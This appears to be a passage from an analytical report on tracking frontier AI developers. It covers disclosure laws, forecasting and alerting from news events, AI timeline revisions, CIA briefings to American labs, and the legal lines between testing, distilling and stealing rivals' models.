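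METR's estimate surprised even specialists. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls this much acceleration due to AI "very unexpected". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic had published an estimate six weeks earlier, in the technical document released with Opus 5.5, of at least a 1.5-times acceleration. A monitor that extracted such figures from developers' documents would have provided much of this information before METR's report came out.

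### Disclosure laws

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has acknowledged that in voluntary reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). A law can require developers to disclose some of what they could otherwise leave out.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. The provision most relevant here requires developers to report to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months on the risks from models they use internally. The law exempts these quarterly reports from public records requests, so the state may learn of a dangerous internal model without public monitors finding out.

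Governments also have limited information about the AI systems that companies use internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the line between exempt research and regulated deployment is unclear, so a company could treat a model that does real work as a research project. Regulators can also find out which internal systems exist only by asking companies, but they need that information to know what to ask for.

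New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it had produced no disclosures by December 2026. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The public frameworks are the most useful part of both laws for a monitor, which can list every company that must publish one, record the date each version appears, and raise an alert when one is missing.

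Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the law to go further. He proposes embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic has begun doing voluntarily. He also suggests a waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a newly trained model to help build a stronger one. Patel would add that the model must be publicly available for at least 90 days of that period, which would give outsiders time to test it before its developer could use it to build the next one.

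## Turning detected events into forecasts and alerts

Once a monitor has confirmed an event, someone has to decide how much it changes the chances of later events and whether to alert anyone that day. Both decisions need a forecast question that a later event record can settle. For example, "Will every paying customer have access to Heron 3 by the end of March 31, UTC?" specifies the event type, the model and the time zone, so the release record can settle it. "Will Northlake release Heron 3 soon?" is too vague.

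### From an event to a probability

Past cases can show how much an event should change a forecast. Suppose an analyst goes through 100 four-week periods at developers similar to Northlake. For each period, the analyst notes whether an unreleased model's name had turned up in a public registry, as "kimi-k3-1" did, and whether a release followed:

| | Release followed | No release |
|---|---|---|
| Name turned up | 12 | 8 |
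| No name turned up | 8 | 72 |

Before anyone checks the registry, the chance of a release in the next four weeks is 20%. If a name has turned up, the chance rises to 12 out of 20, or 60%. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. Names turned up before 60% of the releases and in 10% of the other periods, so the ratio is 6, and odds of 1 to 4 become 6 to 4. If the analyst has checked and found no name, the chance drops to 8 out of 80, or 10%. People easily forget this second update because nobody reports that a name hasn't appeared.

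A second clue usually adds less evidence than the first. Before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, its name appeared in the registry and support for it appeared in SGLang's code, but both came from the same preparations for a launch. Multiplying the odds by 6 for each clue would raise a 20% chance to 90%, which is too high because the clues aren't independent, just as copied articles aren't independent reports. The analyst should instead find out how often a release follows the second clue in periods that already had the first.

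### How Sentinel does it

Sentinel is a small nonprofit that turns news into probabilities every week. It looks for early signs of global catastrophes, and AI is only one of its subjects. In its program, important news means events that could kill more than a million people, and the precursors of such events. An ordinary model release would not qualify, but a model that helped someone make a dangerous virus probably would.

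NunoSempere's *Eye of Sauron* describes a program that draws mainly on Google News, GDELT, a Chinese military news site and Wikipedia's current events page, with a Twitter reader in development. It also reads CNN, the White House's list of presidential actions and announcements of weapons sales. Language models filter the articles, and the program clusters those that pass. A person then reviews the results in a plain text window, where one keystroke can mark a whole cluster as dealt with and a keyword search helps remove duplicates. Forecasters discuss the remaining items and agree on what to include in the weekly brief.

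In 2024 the system handled about 2 million news items a week. By November 2025 the organisation had five part-time forecasters and half of an engineer's time, and was spending about $500 a month on language models, according to *Sentinel*, a fundraising post by its leaders (rai and NunoSempere, 2025). The forecasters cost about $85,000 a year, about 14 times as much as the models, even though they worked for less than the market rate.

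Sentinel wanted to follow about 100,000 Reddit forums. Even a shallow reading would cost roughly 50 cents per forum, or $50,000 to read them all once, which is a hundred times the monthly bill. Sentinel therefore has a cheaper model read everything first and uses the expensive ones only for whatever looks promising. The forecasters also plan to spend less time reading social media and more time deciding what the software should look for.

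The weekly brief gives a probability and the range of the forecasters' estimates. In one brief from autumn 2025, Sentinel estimated a 34% chance, with a range of 20% to 50%, that Nvidia would get permission to sell its Blackwell chips directly to China before May 1, 2026. The question named the two chips that qualified, so permission to sell an older chip would not have counted. The range is useful because it shows how much the forecasters disagree, although five people who read the same articles can all be wrong in the same direction.

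The same brief put the chance of a US airstrike on Venezuelan soil before December 2025 at 52%, down from 61% a week earlier. Nearly all of that drop could be due to a week passing without a strike, rather than to calming news. If about five weeks remained when the forecast was 61%, and a strike was equally likely in each of them, one week without a strike would lower it to 53%. Forecasts that a model will be released by a deadline should fall in the same way as the deadline approaches without a release, so a monitor that updates them only when an article arrives will leave them too high.

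### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = ((p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²) / n

Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Four forecasts about Northlake might turn out like this:

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
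|---|---|---|---|
| Releases Heron 3 by March 31 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Publishes its weights by then | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Withdraws an older model | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Tops the capability index | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |

The squared differences add up to 0.50, so the Brier score is 0.125. The last forecast accounts for most of it, although 40% was only 10 points short of even odds.

Squared-error scoring penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The squared difference between the forecast and the outcome is 0.95, and the worst possible score for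 a single forecast is 1.

Sentinel's own score in November 2025 was 0.1777, which is better than always answering 50%. Little else can be inferred about the forecasters from it, because the score depends so much on how difficult the questions are. The brief with the Venezuela forecast also gave a 2.2% chance that the United States would conduct a certain kind of nuclear test before 2027. If no test takes place, that forecast will add a squared difference of 0.0005. The 52% forecast on Venezuela would add at least 0.23 whatever happened. Sentinel could therefore improve its average by asking about unlikely events more often, without getting better at forecasting.

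How good a score is also depends on how often the events happen. If a tenth of the events on a list happen, someone who answers 10% every time will score 0.09, so 0.1777 would be a poor score. If half of them happen and there are few clues, 0.1777 could be excellent. rai and NunoSempere say they don't know what to compare their score with. They suggest the forecasting site Metaculus's score on AI questions, or the scores of individual members of Samotsvety, a well-known forecasting team. Neither comparison would be conclusive unless those forecasts were for the same questions and made at about the same time.

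A monitor of AI developers can compare its forecasts fairly with those from other methods without much work. On the day it publishes a forecast, it can save the base rate from past cases, the prediction market price if there is one, and the answer of a language model that has read the same records. After 50 or 100 questions, it can score all four sets of forecasts. If its own forecasts don't beat the base rate, reading the news has not improved them.

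### When to send an alert

A forecast of 12% may be a reason to call one person at midnight and no reason to bother another. Suppose that p is the probability of the event, C is the cost of a false alarm, and L is the loss from a missed event that an alert would have prevented. Sending an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − p. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × L. An alert is worthwhile when silence costs more:

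p × L > (1 − p) × C

p × (C + L) > C

p > C / (C + L)

If a missed event costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. For the bank's security team, a false alarm might mean $20,000 of unnecessary weekend repairs, and a missed event might mean $180,000 in damage that the repairs would have prevented. The team should start the repairs when the chance of an attack exceeds 10%. If the repairs would stop only half of the damage, the preventable damage falls to $90,000 and the threshold rises to about 18%.

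Most alerts near a low threshold will be false, even if the forecasts are good. When well-calibrated forecasters give events a 10% chance, about nine in ten of those events don't happen. Recipients should know this before the first alert, or they may conclude after a few false alarms that the system is broken. False alarms also make people slower to respond to the next alert, and C should account for this delay. If a forecast moves back and forth between 9% and 11%, the monitor can avoid repeated alerts by sending one when the forecast passes 10% and no more until it has dropped below 5% and passed 10% again.

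A third option is often to pay someone to check. Suppose a reviewer can find out for $4,000 whether the threat to the bank is real. If a missed event costs $180,000, checking is better than silence whenever the probability of a real threat is above about 2%. Checking is better than an immediate alert whenever that probability is below 80%, because the expected cost of a false alarm is then more than $4,000. The threshold for calling the reviewer is therefore much lower than the threshold for alerting the bank. This assumes that the reviewer gets the right answer before the damage happens, which is reasonable for a suspicious headline about a release but less so for an attack already in progress.

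False alarms and missed events harm some readers more than others, so a monitor should publish the probability and let each subscriber choose a threshold. Sentinel's plans from November 2025 would allow something like this. It wanted $130,000 to build an alert system and run it for a year. People could join by text message, phone call, Signal, WhatsApp or a direct link to their own software. Volunteers would state their skills when they signed up, so Sentinel could find the right people in a crisis. Sentinel had cut back its emergency response work that year for lack of money, and it acknowledged that much of its impact depended on whether anyone acted on its warnings.

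### Forecasts from language models and markets

A language model can make the forecasts in addition to doing the first reading. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a system that writes search queries, retrieves news articles, summarises the relevant ones and averages several forecasts from them. It scored 0.179 on questions from forecasting sites, while the combined forecasts of the sites' users scored 0.149. Sentinel's forecasters had almost the same score as the system, 0.1777, but they answered different questions, so the scores don't show that the two were equally good.

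ForecastBench makes a fairer comparison because people and models answer questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in the models' training data. When the Forecasting Research Institute updated it in autumn 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* compared this result with predictions by the statistician Nate Silver, who expected models to take 10 to 15 years to match the top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one to two. A straight line through the models' scores reached the superforecasters' level in late 2026, much closer to Cowen's prediction. The leading models are now several generations past GPT-4.5, so a monitor should test one on its own questions before paying people to answer all of them.

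Such a test has to use questions whose outcomes are not yet known. If an analyst asks a model in December whether Moonshot would publish K3.1 Pro's weights by November 4, a search may return an article that gives the answer. Limiting the search by date may not prevent this, because news sites update old pages and add links to later stories. The model may then appear to have predicted an outcome that was in its search results.

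Prediction markets are another source of ready-made forecasts. A contract might pay $1 if Northlake releases Heron 3 by March 31 and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents suggests a chance of about 30%. The price moves within minutes of a credible leak, so it is useful as an alarm. If it jumps from 30 to 70 cents overnight without any news, the odds have changed as much as they would after a clue with a likelihood ratio of 5.4, and the monitor should look for the reason.

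One possible reason is that somebody at Northlake is trading. Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Two months earlier, traders had suspected that an anonymous Polymarket account belonged to a Google insider, after it won several unlikely bets on the company's search rankings. The account had also profited from bets on the release date of Gemini 3. Insider trading is unfair to other traders, but it makes the price a better forecast, and a monitor can use the information without knowing who supplied it.

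The price can also be misleading. In a market with few traders, a few thousand dollars may be enough to move the price, and a supporter or prankster can spend that much to start a rumour. The monitor should therefore record the amount traded and the number of accounts along with the price. It should also watch for circular evidence. If a website reports that "markets expect Heron 3 this week" and traders buy because of the article, the article and the new price are not independent evidence.

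Markets' forecasts of release dates are easy to score because each contract has a deadline and a price history. The price two weeks before the deadline is a better test than the price on the last day, which will nearly always look good because most of the uncertainty has gone by then. The contract's wording also matters. K3.1 Pro's hosted release and its weights came out twelve days apart, so a contract on one would have had a different answer from a contract on the other during that time.

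### Events or trend lines

Sentinel's leaders, rai and NunoSempere, argue for watching events rather than extrapolating trends. They value the benchmark trends of Epoch AI and METR but consider them "too brittle in a large swath of futures". Trend lines would not have helped anyone anticipate delusions among chatbot users, which Sentinel looked for on Reddit, or advances in autonomous drones.

They are more critical of detailed scenarios, such as those of the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. A scenario depends on many steps in a row, and if five steps each have an 80% chance, all five will happen only about a third of the time. A factor the scenario left out, such as public anger about data centres' water use, could also change the course of events.

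But people who follow events have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and extending the trend line would have given better forecasts. For example, a spring 2026 survey asked for forecasts of METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey began on April 20, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

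Those answers imply that the horizon doubles every seven to eight months. Earlier that month, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. If the 80% horizon follows the same trend, even the old estimate gives 4.3 hours by the end of the year, and the new ones give 5.5 to 6.4 hours. All three groups' answers therefore imply a slowdown.

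Forecasters seem to habitually underestimate AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred. In March 2025, Todd had published figures for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026, and those were too low as well. Trend lines were more accurate than most people's judgment, but they fell behind when progress sped up.

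A trend line in benchmark scores also doesn't show how closely those scores track real ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will match people, because one of them thinks the connection between benchmarks and real ability is weaker.

The forecast revisions of November 2026 are the best recent test of both approaches. The AI Futures Project relies heavily on trends, and its forecasts had already moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was the faster doubling time. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that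 he cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, so a single release had changed how he read the trend. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, reported almost no change.

On November 5, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of an effect that large by November was below 4%. Kokotajlo had given even odds that an AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all of them expected it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down, and they called METR's report the biggest single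 reason for the change.

The trend models missed the acceleration. Reading more news articles would probably not have revealed it much sooner, because the best evidence was inside one company.

METR's report was an event, and it changed forecasts within days, which supports Sentinel's view. But its contents were measurements of a trend, and the forecasters needed further trend lines to turn them into dates:

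| Method in the November update | Arrival of an AI that can replace the best researchers |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
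| The group's own model, keeping only runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

The agreement among the five methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on METR's report or Anthropic's own data. The February date deserves the most caution because it comes from a model that had just failed to predict the acceleration. When the forecasters also required the model's runs to match their lower estimate for May, the date moved later. They could not say with confidence why the model had been wrong.

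METR's estimate is also quite uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The figure of 1.7 is close to 2 raised to the power 0.8, which is one way of attributing 80% of a doubling to AI. The same calculation gives only 1.3 when applied to the 1.4 that METR found when it included other developers' models. Cotra drew the most dramatic conclusion, that what she called a "naive" extrapolation of the acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

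The *AI 2027* scenario was more accurate than Sentinel's argument would predict, though not on every point. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to 75% after more data came in. Most of the scenario's descriptions of the AI industry were on schedule. If METR was right, AI was speeding up research by November as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. This speedup was the scenario's central prediction, and a forecaster who had rejected the scenario because its benchmark predictions were late would have missed it.

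A monitor of AI developers does better to start a forecast from the trend and adjust it when events give a reason to. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) applied this method to a year of releases. Progress on software tasks had been on or slightly above the trend, so the author moved toward expecting fast progress to last longer, but saw no particular reason to expect much faster progress over the next two years.

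A monitor can do the same calculation before each release. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, and the frontier had been gaining about 2.2 points a month. If Northlake takes the lead in February with a score of 181, that matches the trend, and the monitor should barely change its forecasts, even if many articles call the model a breakthrough. A score of 190 would be about four months ahead of the trend. The monitor should then check the score and, if it is correct, raise its estimate of the pace and recalculate every forecast that depends on that estimate.

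## How governments and AI companies gather intelligence on rivals

On December 8, 2026, the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA had begun giving American AI developers secret briefings on China's AI work. Public monitors can't see the evidence behind such briefings, but governments and companies also learn a lot about foreign developers from published papers and from tests that outsiders could repeat.

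### What CAISI has to find out

CAISI, the government centre that estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag at eight months, does the public part of this work in the United States. Its mandate comes from the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the plan directs CAISI to study leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI must also assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and the risk of security flaws or foreign influence in adversaries' models.

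Adoption is hard to measure. In autumn 2025 CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. But DeepSeek became famous that January, when it released R1, so a large rise was almost certain. Download counts can also include repeat downloads by the same company, and they miss companies that only use the model through an API.

CAISI awkwardly combines testing foreign models with serving as American developers' main contact in the government and helping to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, the commerce secretary announced that American AI "dominates". This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but a monitor should use the scores in CAISI's tables rather than the secretary's summary.

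### The CIA's briefings

The *Post*'s story rests on three unnamed people. Raw Story's *CIA smashes decades-old taboo by sharing top-secret intel with private companies* (2026) describes them as one current official with direct knowledge and two former officials who had been briefed on the new policy. They did not all confirm the same things:

| Claim | Who told the *Post* | Status |
|---|---|---|
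| The CIA briefs American developers on China's AI work | All three | Probably true |
| A new CIA unit handles the sharing | One former official | Single source |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are among the companies | The current official and one former official | The *Post* could not confirm it |
| Congress has been notified | The current official | Single source |
| How detailed the intelligence is | Nobody | Unknown |

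Only one of the three sources had direct knowledge, and the two former officials may have learned of the policy at the same meeting, so the story has between one and three independent origins. TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) adds that the CIA declined to comment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not respond, and the companies either declined or did not respond. The lack of a denial is weak evidence that the story is true, since an intelligence agency would probably decline to comment on a false story too.

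Stan (2026), summarising the *Post*'s account in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*, writes that the briefings reportedly cover China's AI strategy, where Chinese developers are advancing or struggling, and which American technologies Chinese spies are trying to get. Stan also notes that the newspaper disclosed a content partnership with OpenAI, one of the companies named.

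Within a day, copies of the story had the usual small differences. Stan dated the *Post*'s report to Tuesday, but The Express Tribune's *CIA shares secret intelligence on China’s AI efforts with US tech firms* (2026), a Turkish agency's story in a Pakistani newspaper, dated it to Wednesday, possibly because of time zones. Stan called the fifth company SpaceXSI, and the others called it xAI. A program that counted articles and names would mistake one report about five companies for several reports about six.

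The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, told Axios on the same day that it was working with AI developers to defend them against foreign intelligence services. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that these services target the companies' "models, research, and people". Warning a company that spies are after its weights is much less controversial than briefing it on a competitor's progress, and the NSA's statement does not confirm that the CIA provides such briefings.

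### The rule the CIA may have broken

For decades, American presidents and CIA directors said that the country's spies did not steal foreign companies' secrets to help American ones. Barack Obama included this policy in a presidential directive in 2014, and Joe Biden repeated it in an executive order in 2022. TechSpot quotes Biden's order as forbidding the collection of "foreign private commercial intelligence", but the official text in the Federal Register, *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022), uses "information" instead of "intelligence". If other articles repeat the error, a monitor can use it as a clue to which articles copied from others.

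The official text is also narrower than most of the coverage suggests. It bars agencies from gathering foreign firms' commercial secrets in order to give American business an edge, and allows them to collect such information only to protect national security. This leaves the CIA two possible defences:

- The order governs signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other electronic signals. It does not mention secrets that a human source hands over.
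- The order limits the purpose of collecting information. If the CIA collects a Chinese developer's plans to protect national security, the wording does not clearly forbid it from telling OpenAI about them afterwards.

The CIA would not tell the *Post* how it reconciles the briefings with the order. On the available evidence, it has probably abandoned the old policy, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken the order. The order was apparently still in use in September 2025, when staff of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) published *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards*, which examined how the agencies were applying it.

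The old policy always had exceptions. TechSpot notes that during the Cold War the CIA stole Soviet weapons plans and gave them to American defence contractors, who used them to design better aircraft and missiles. The agency has also long studied other countries' technology for the government's own use. Officials regularly warn companies about hackers, often without revealing how they know.

In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). On September 8, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said publicly that information held by Chinese companies in AI, chips and biotechnology could count as intelligence. He did not mention sharing such intelligence with American companies. *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying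 against China* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, objected that this logic would turn anything China does well into a security threat.

A month later, David Cohen made the case for doing exactly that. Cohen was the CIA's deputy director under both Obama and Biden. Cohen (2026), in *The Case for Economic Espionage*, argues that the ban made sense when governments developed most of the technology that mattered for security and the United States had more secrets to lose than to gain. Private companies now do much of that work, and China spies on them anyway. Cohen cites a count of 224 Chinese-sponsored espionage incidents against the United States from 2000 to 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology. (The count can include only incidents that somebody detected and made public.)

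Cohen would allow spying only on adversaries' companies and would share the results only in named areas of advanced technology. 观察者网's *CIA前高官直说了：咱们要明着偷中国技术* (2026), a Chinese article based on a *South China Morning Post* report, reports the objections of Peter Chase, a former American diplomat. Chase thinks a government handing out valuable secrets would invite corruption, and that choosing the recipients would be a mess. He also asks who would file a patent in a country known for stealing technology and giving it to other firms.

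Who gets the briefings matters especially in AI. If the government briefs only the five named companies, it favours them over smaller American competitors, but briefing every developer makes the secrets more likely to leak.

*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2026* (2026) records that Mao, speaking for China, was "gravely concerned" and accused US intelligence agencies of treating competition as a security issue and stealing other countries' trade secrets. She was replying to a question about the *Post*'s story and said that she had noticed the reports, so her answer is not independent evidence that the briefings exist. American officials, for their part, have repeatedly accused China of breaking a 2015 agreement between Xi Jinping and Obama that neither government would knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain.

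### China's open-source system

China built a large state system for reading foreign science long before it had any AI companies. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China was founded in 1956. It and similar institutes in ministries and provinces collect, translate and index foreign papers, patents, standards and conference proceedings, and summarize them for officials, laboratories and companies. Most of this is legal, ordinary library work.

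In 1991 two Chinese specialists, Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao, published a manual on collecting foreign defence science. They estimated that open sources could meet 80% or more of the need, leaving the rest to secret methods. Nobody can check the figure, and it comes from people who read open sources for a living. But the approach suits AI unusually well, because American researchers published most of the basic methods behind today's models. Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, for instance, described the design in enough detail for others to build one.

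William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared the American and Chinese systems in *China's STI Operations* (2021). They found that American agencies mainly used open sources to support secret ones, whereas Chinese analysts turned to open sources first. They proposed a national centre to analyse foreign science for the US government. CAISI now does a small part of that job by testing finished models, but it does not read the research behind them.

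Open sources are becoming less useful for tracking both American and Chinese developers. Leading American developers publish far fewer details of their training than they did in 2020, and China has made some research riskier for foreigners. Its revised counter-espionage law of 2023 covers documents and data "related to national security and interests", which the law does not define precisely. In October 2026, according to 观察者网, the Chinese government proposed new trade secret rules and export restrictions on 14 technologies, some of them in AI. An analyst in London runs little risk by reading Moonshot's public pages, but interviewing engineers in Beijing could be much riskier.

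### How developers watch each other

Developers say little about how they study competitors, so most of the evidence comes from their products and disputes. Major releases come with a table of rivals' benchmark scores, which the company got either by running the rivals' models or by copying their published results. Anthropic staff published an analysis of GLM-5.3's hacking ability within weeks of the model's release.

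AI companies routinely test rivals' models, as a dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI showed. In August 2025, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said this use broke its terms, but that OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard practice. Later that month, the two companies published the results of safety tests they had agreed to run on each other's models.

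When a company tests a rival's model through an API, the rival may also be gathering information about the company. It can see how many requests arrive, when they arrive, and often what they contain. A burst of difficult chip-design questions from the company's account could reveal what it is working on.

Employees also carry knowledge between companies. California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, refuses to enforce nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. An engineer can move to a rival and use everything she has learned about training models, provided she doesn't take files or reveal trade secrets. That boundary is difficult to police because she can remember valuable information, such as which experiments failed, without copying any files.

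Direct exchanges carry a different legal risk. If two developers told each other their release dates or agreed to delay a model, competition authorities might treat this as an illegal restraint of trade, even if both were trying to make the technology safer.

### Reading, testing, distilling and stealing

The legal position becomes less comfortable as a company moves from reading about a rival's model to using it, copying its abilities, and taking the model itself. The table gives the general position in the United States:

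| Activity | Example | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public material | Collecting a rival's papers, job adverts and release notes | Generally legal, though copyright and website terms can limit mass copying |
| Testing a product | Running 500 benchmark questions through a rival's API | Generally legal, but may breach the rival's terms |
| Extracting abilities | Training a model on millions of the rival's answers | Usually a breach of the rival's terms; other law is unsettled |
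| Theft | Copying weights or source code from the rival's computers | A serious crime |

Even public pages carry some restrictions. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that hiQ had probably not broken the main US anti-hacking law by using a program to collect public LinkedIn profiles, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. A monitoring program that fetches a developer's policy page twice a day is unlikely to draw a legal challenge, but one that copies an entire website for resale might.

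Terms of service mostly determine how companies may test a rival's models. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models, and Anthropic's contain a similar ban. Under Anthropic's terms, asking Claude 500 mathematics questions and publishing the score is different from asking the same questions and training a new model on the answers, even though Anthropic's computers would receive identical requests.

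Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to improve smaller ones. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly permits distillation, so American companies may distil it. The dispute is over companies that distil closed models without permission. On September 8, 2026, the day of Ellis's remarks, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued an advisory accusing China-based AI companies of "malicious distillation". Townsend (2026) explains in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the aim is to capture a model's answers, understand how it reasons and train a different model on the result.

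Anthropic had already said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so no single account had to look very unusual. The total is about 5,000 times the number of requests Dai and colleagues needed for one run of their refusal monitor. Anthropic competes with all three companies and wants tighter controls on China, but it also has far better data on its own accounts than anyone else.

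It is less clear whether distillation breaks any law besides contract law. US trade secret law expressly allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. A Chinese company could argue that it did just that. The developer could reply that using fake accounts and disguising locations is deception, which the same law treats as improper. Copyright offers the developer little help, since US law generally protects only works with a human author.

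Distillation also changes what estimates of lag mean. If part of Moonshot's progress comes from training on Claude's answers, its three-month lag measures how quickly it can follow Anthropic, and that lag might grow if Anthropic managed to cut off Moonshot's access to Claude.

The law on theft is much clearer. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 sets a maximum of 15 years in prison for stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government and 10 years for stealing one for commercial gain. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both offences. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI computers to a personal account while working with Chinese start-ups. When spies act for their own government, their country's law usually permits the work, the target country's law punishes it, and no general international treaty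 prohibits it.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

A developer's knowledge of its rivals can change how carefully it handles its own models, because some safety policies depend partly on what other companies do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework specifies the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

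OpenAI could reasonably argue that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a rival model that meets its High threshold for hacking but was released without safeguards comparable to its own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the model about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5, and OpenAI had rated a much earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for hacking in February 2026. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and try to remove its safeguards. The record of the weights release and AISI's tests would provide most of the evidence OpenAI needed.

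The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival would then be very weak, since almost any safeguard is stronger than one that users can remove. The decision to loosen safeguards would depend almost entirely on the judgment about overall risk. Most criminals can't run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, so looser safeguards on a model that costs $20 a month could still add a lot of risk.

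If the CIA told OpenAI that a Chinese developer had an unreleased model at the Critical level, the briefing might convince OpenAI's executives. But they could not publish it, and the framework requires them to share information that supports their decision.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to hold back a model if the required safeguards weren't ready, with an exception that resembled OpenAI's. A rewrite that month dropped the promise to stop unilaterally. *TIME* reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

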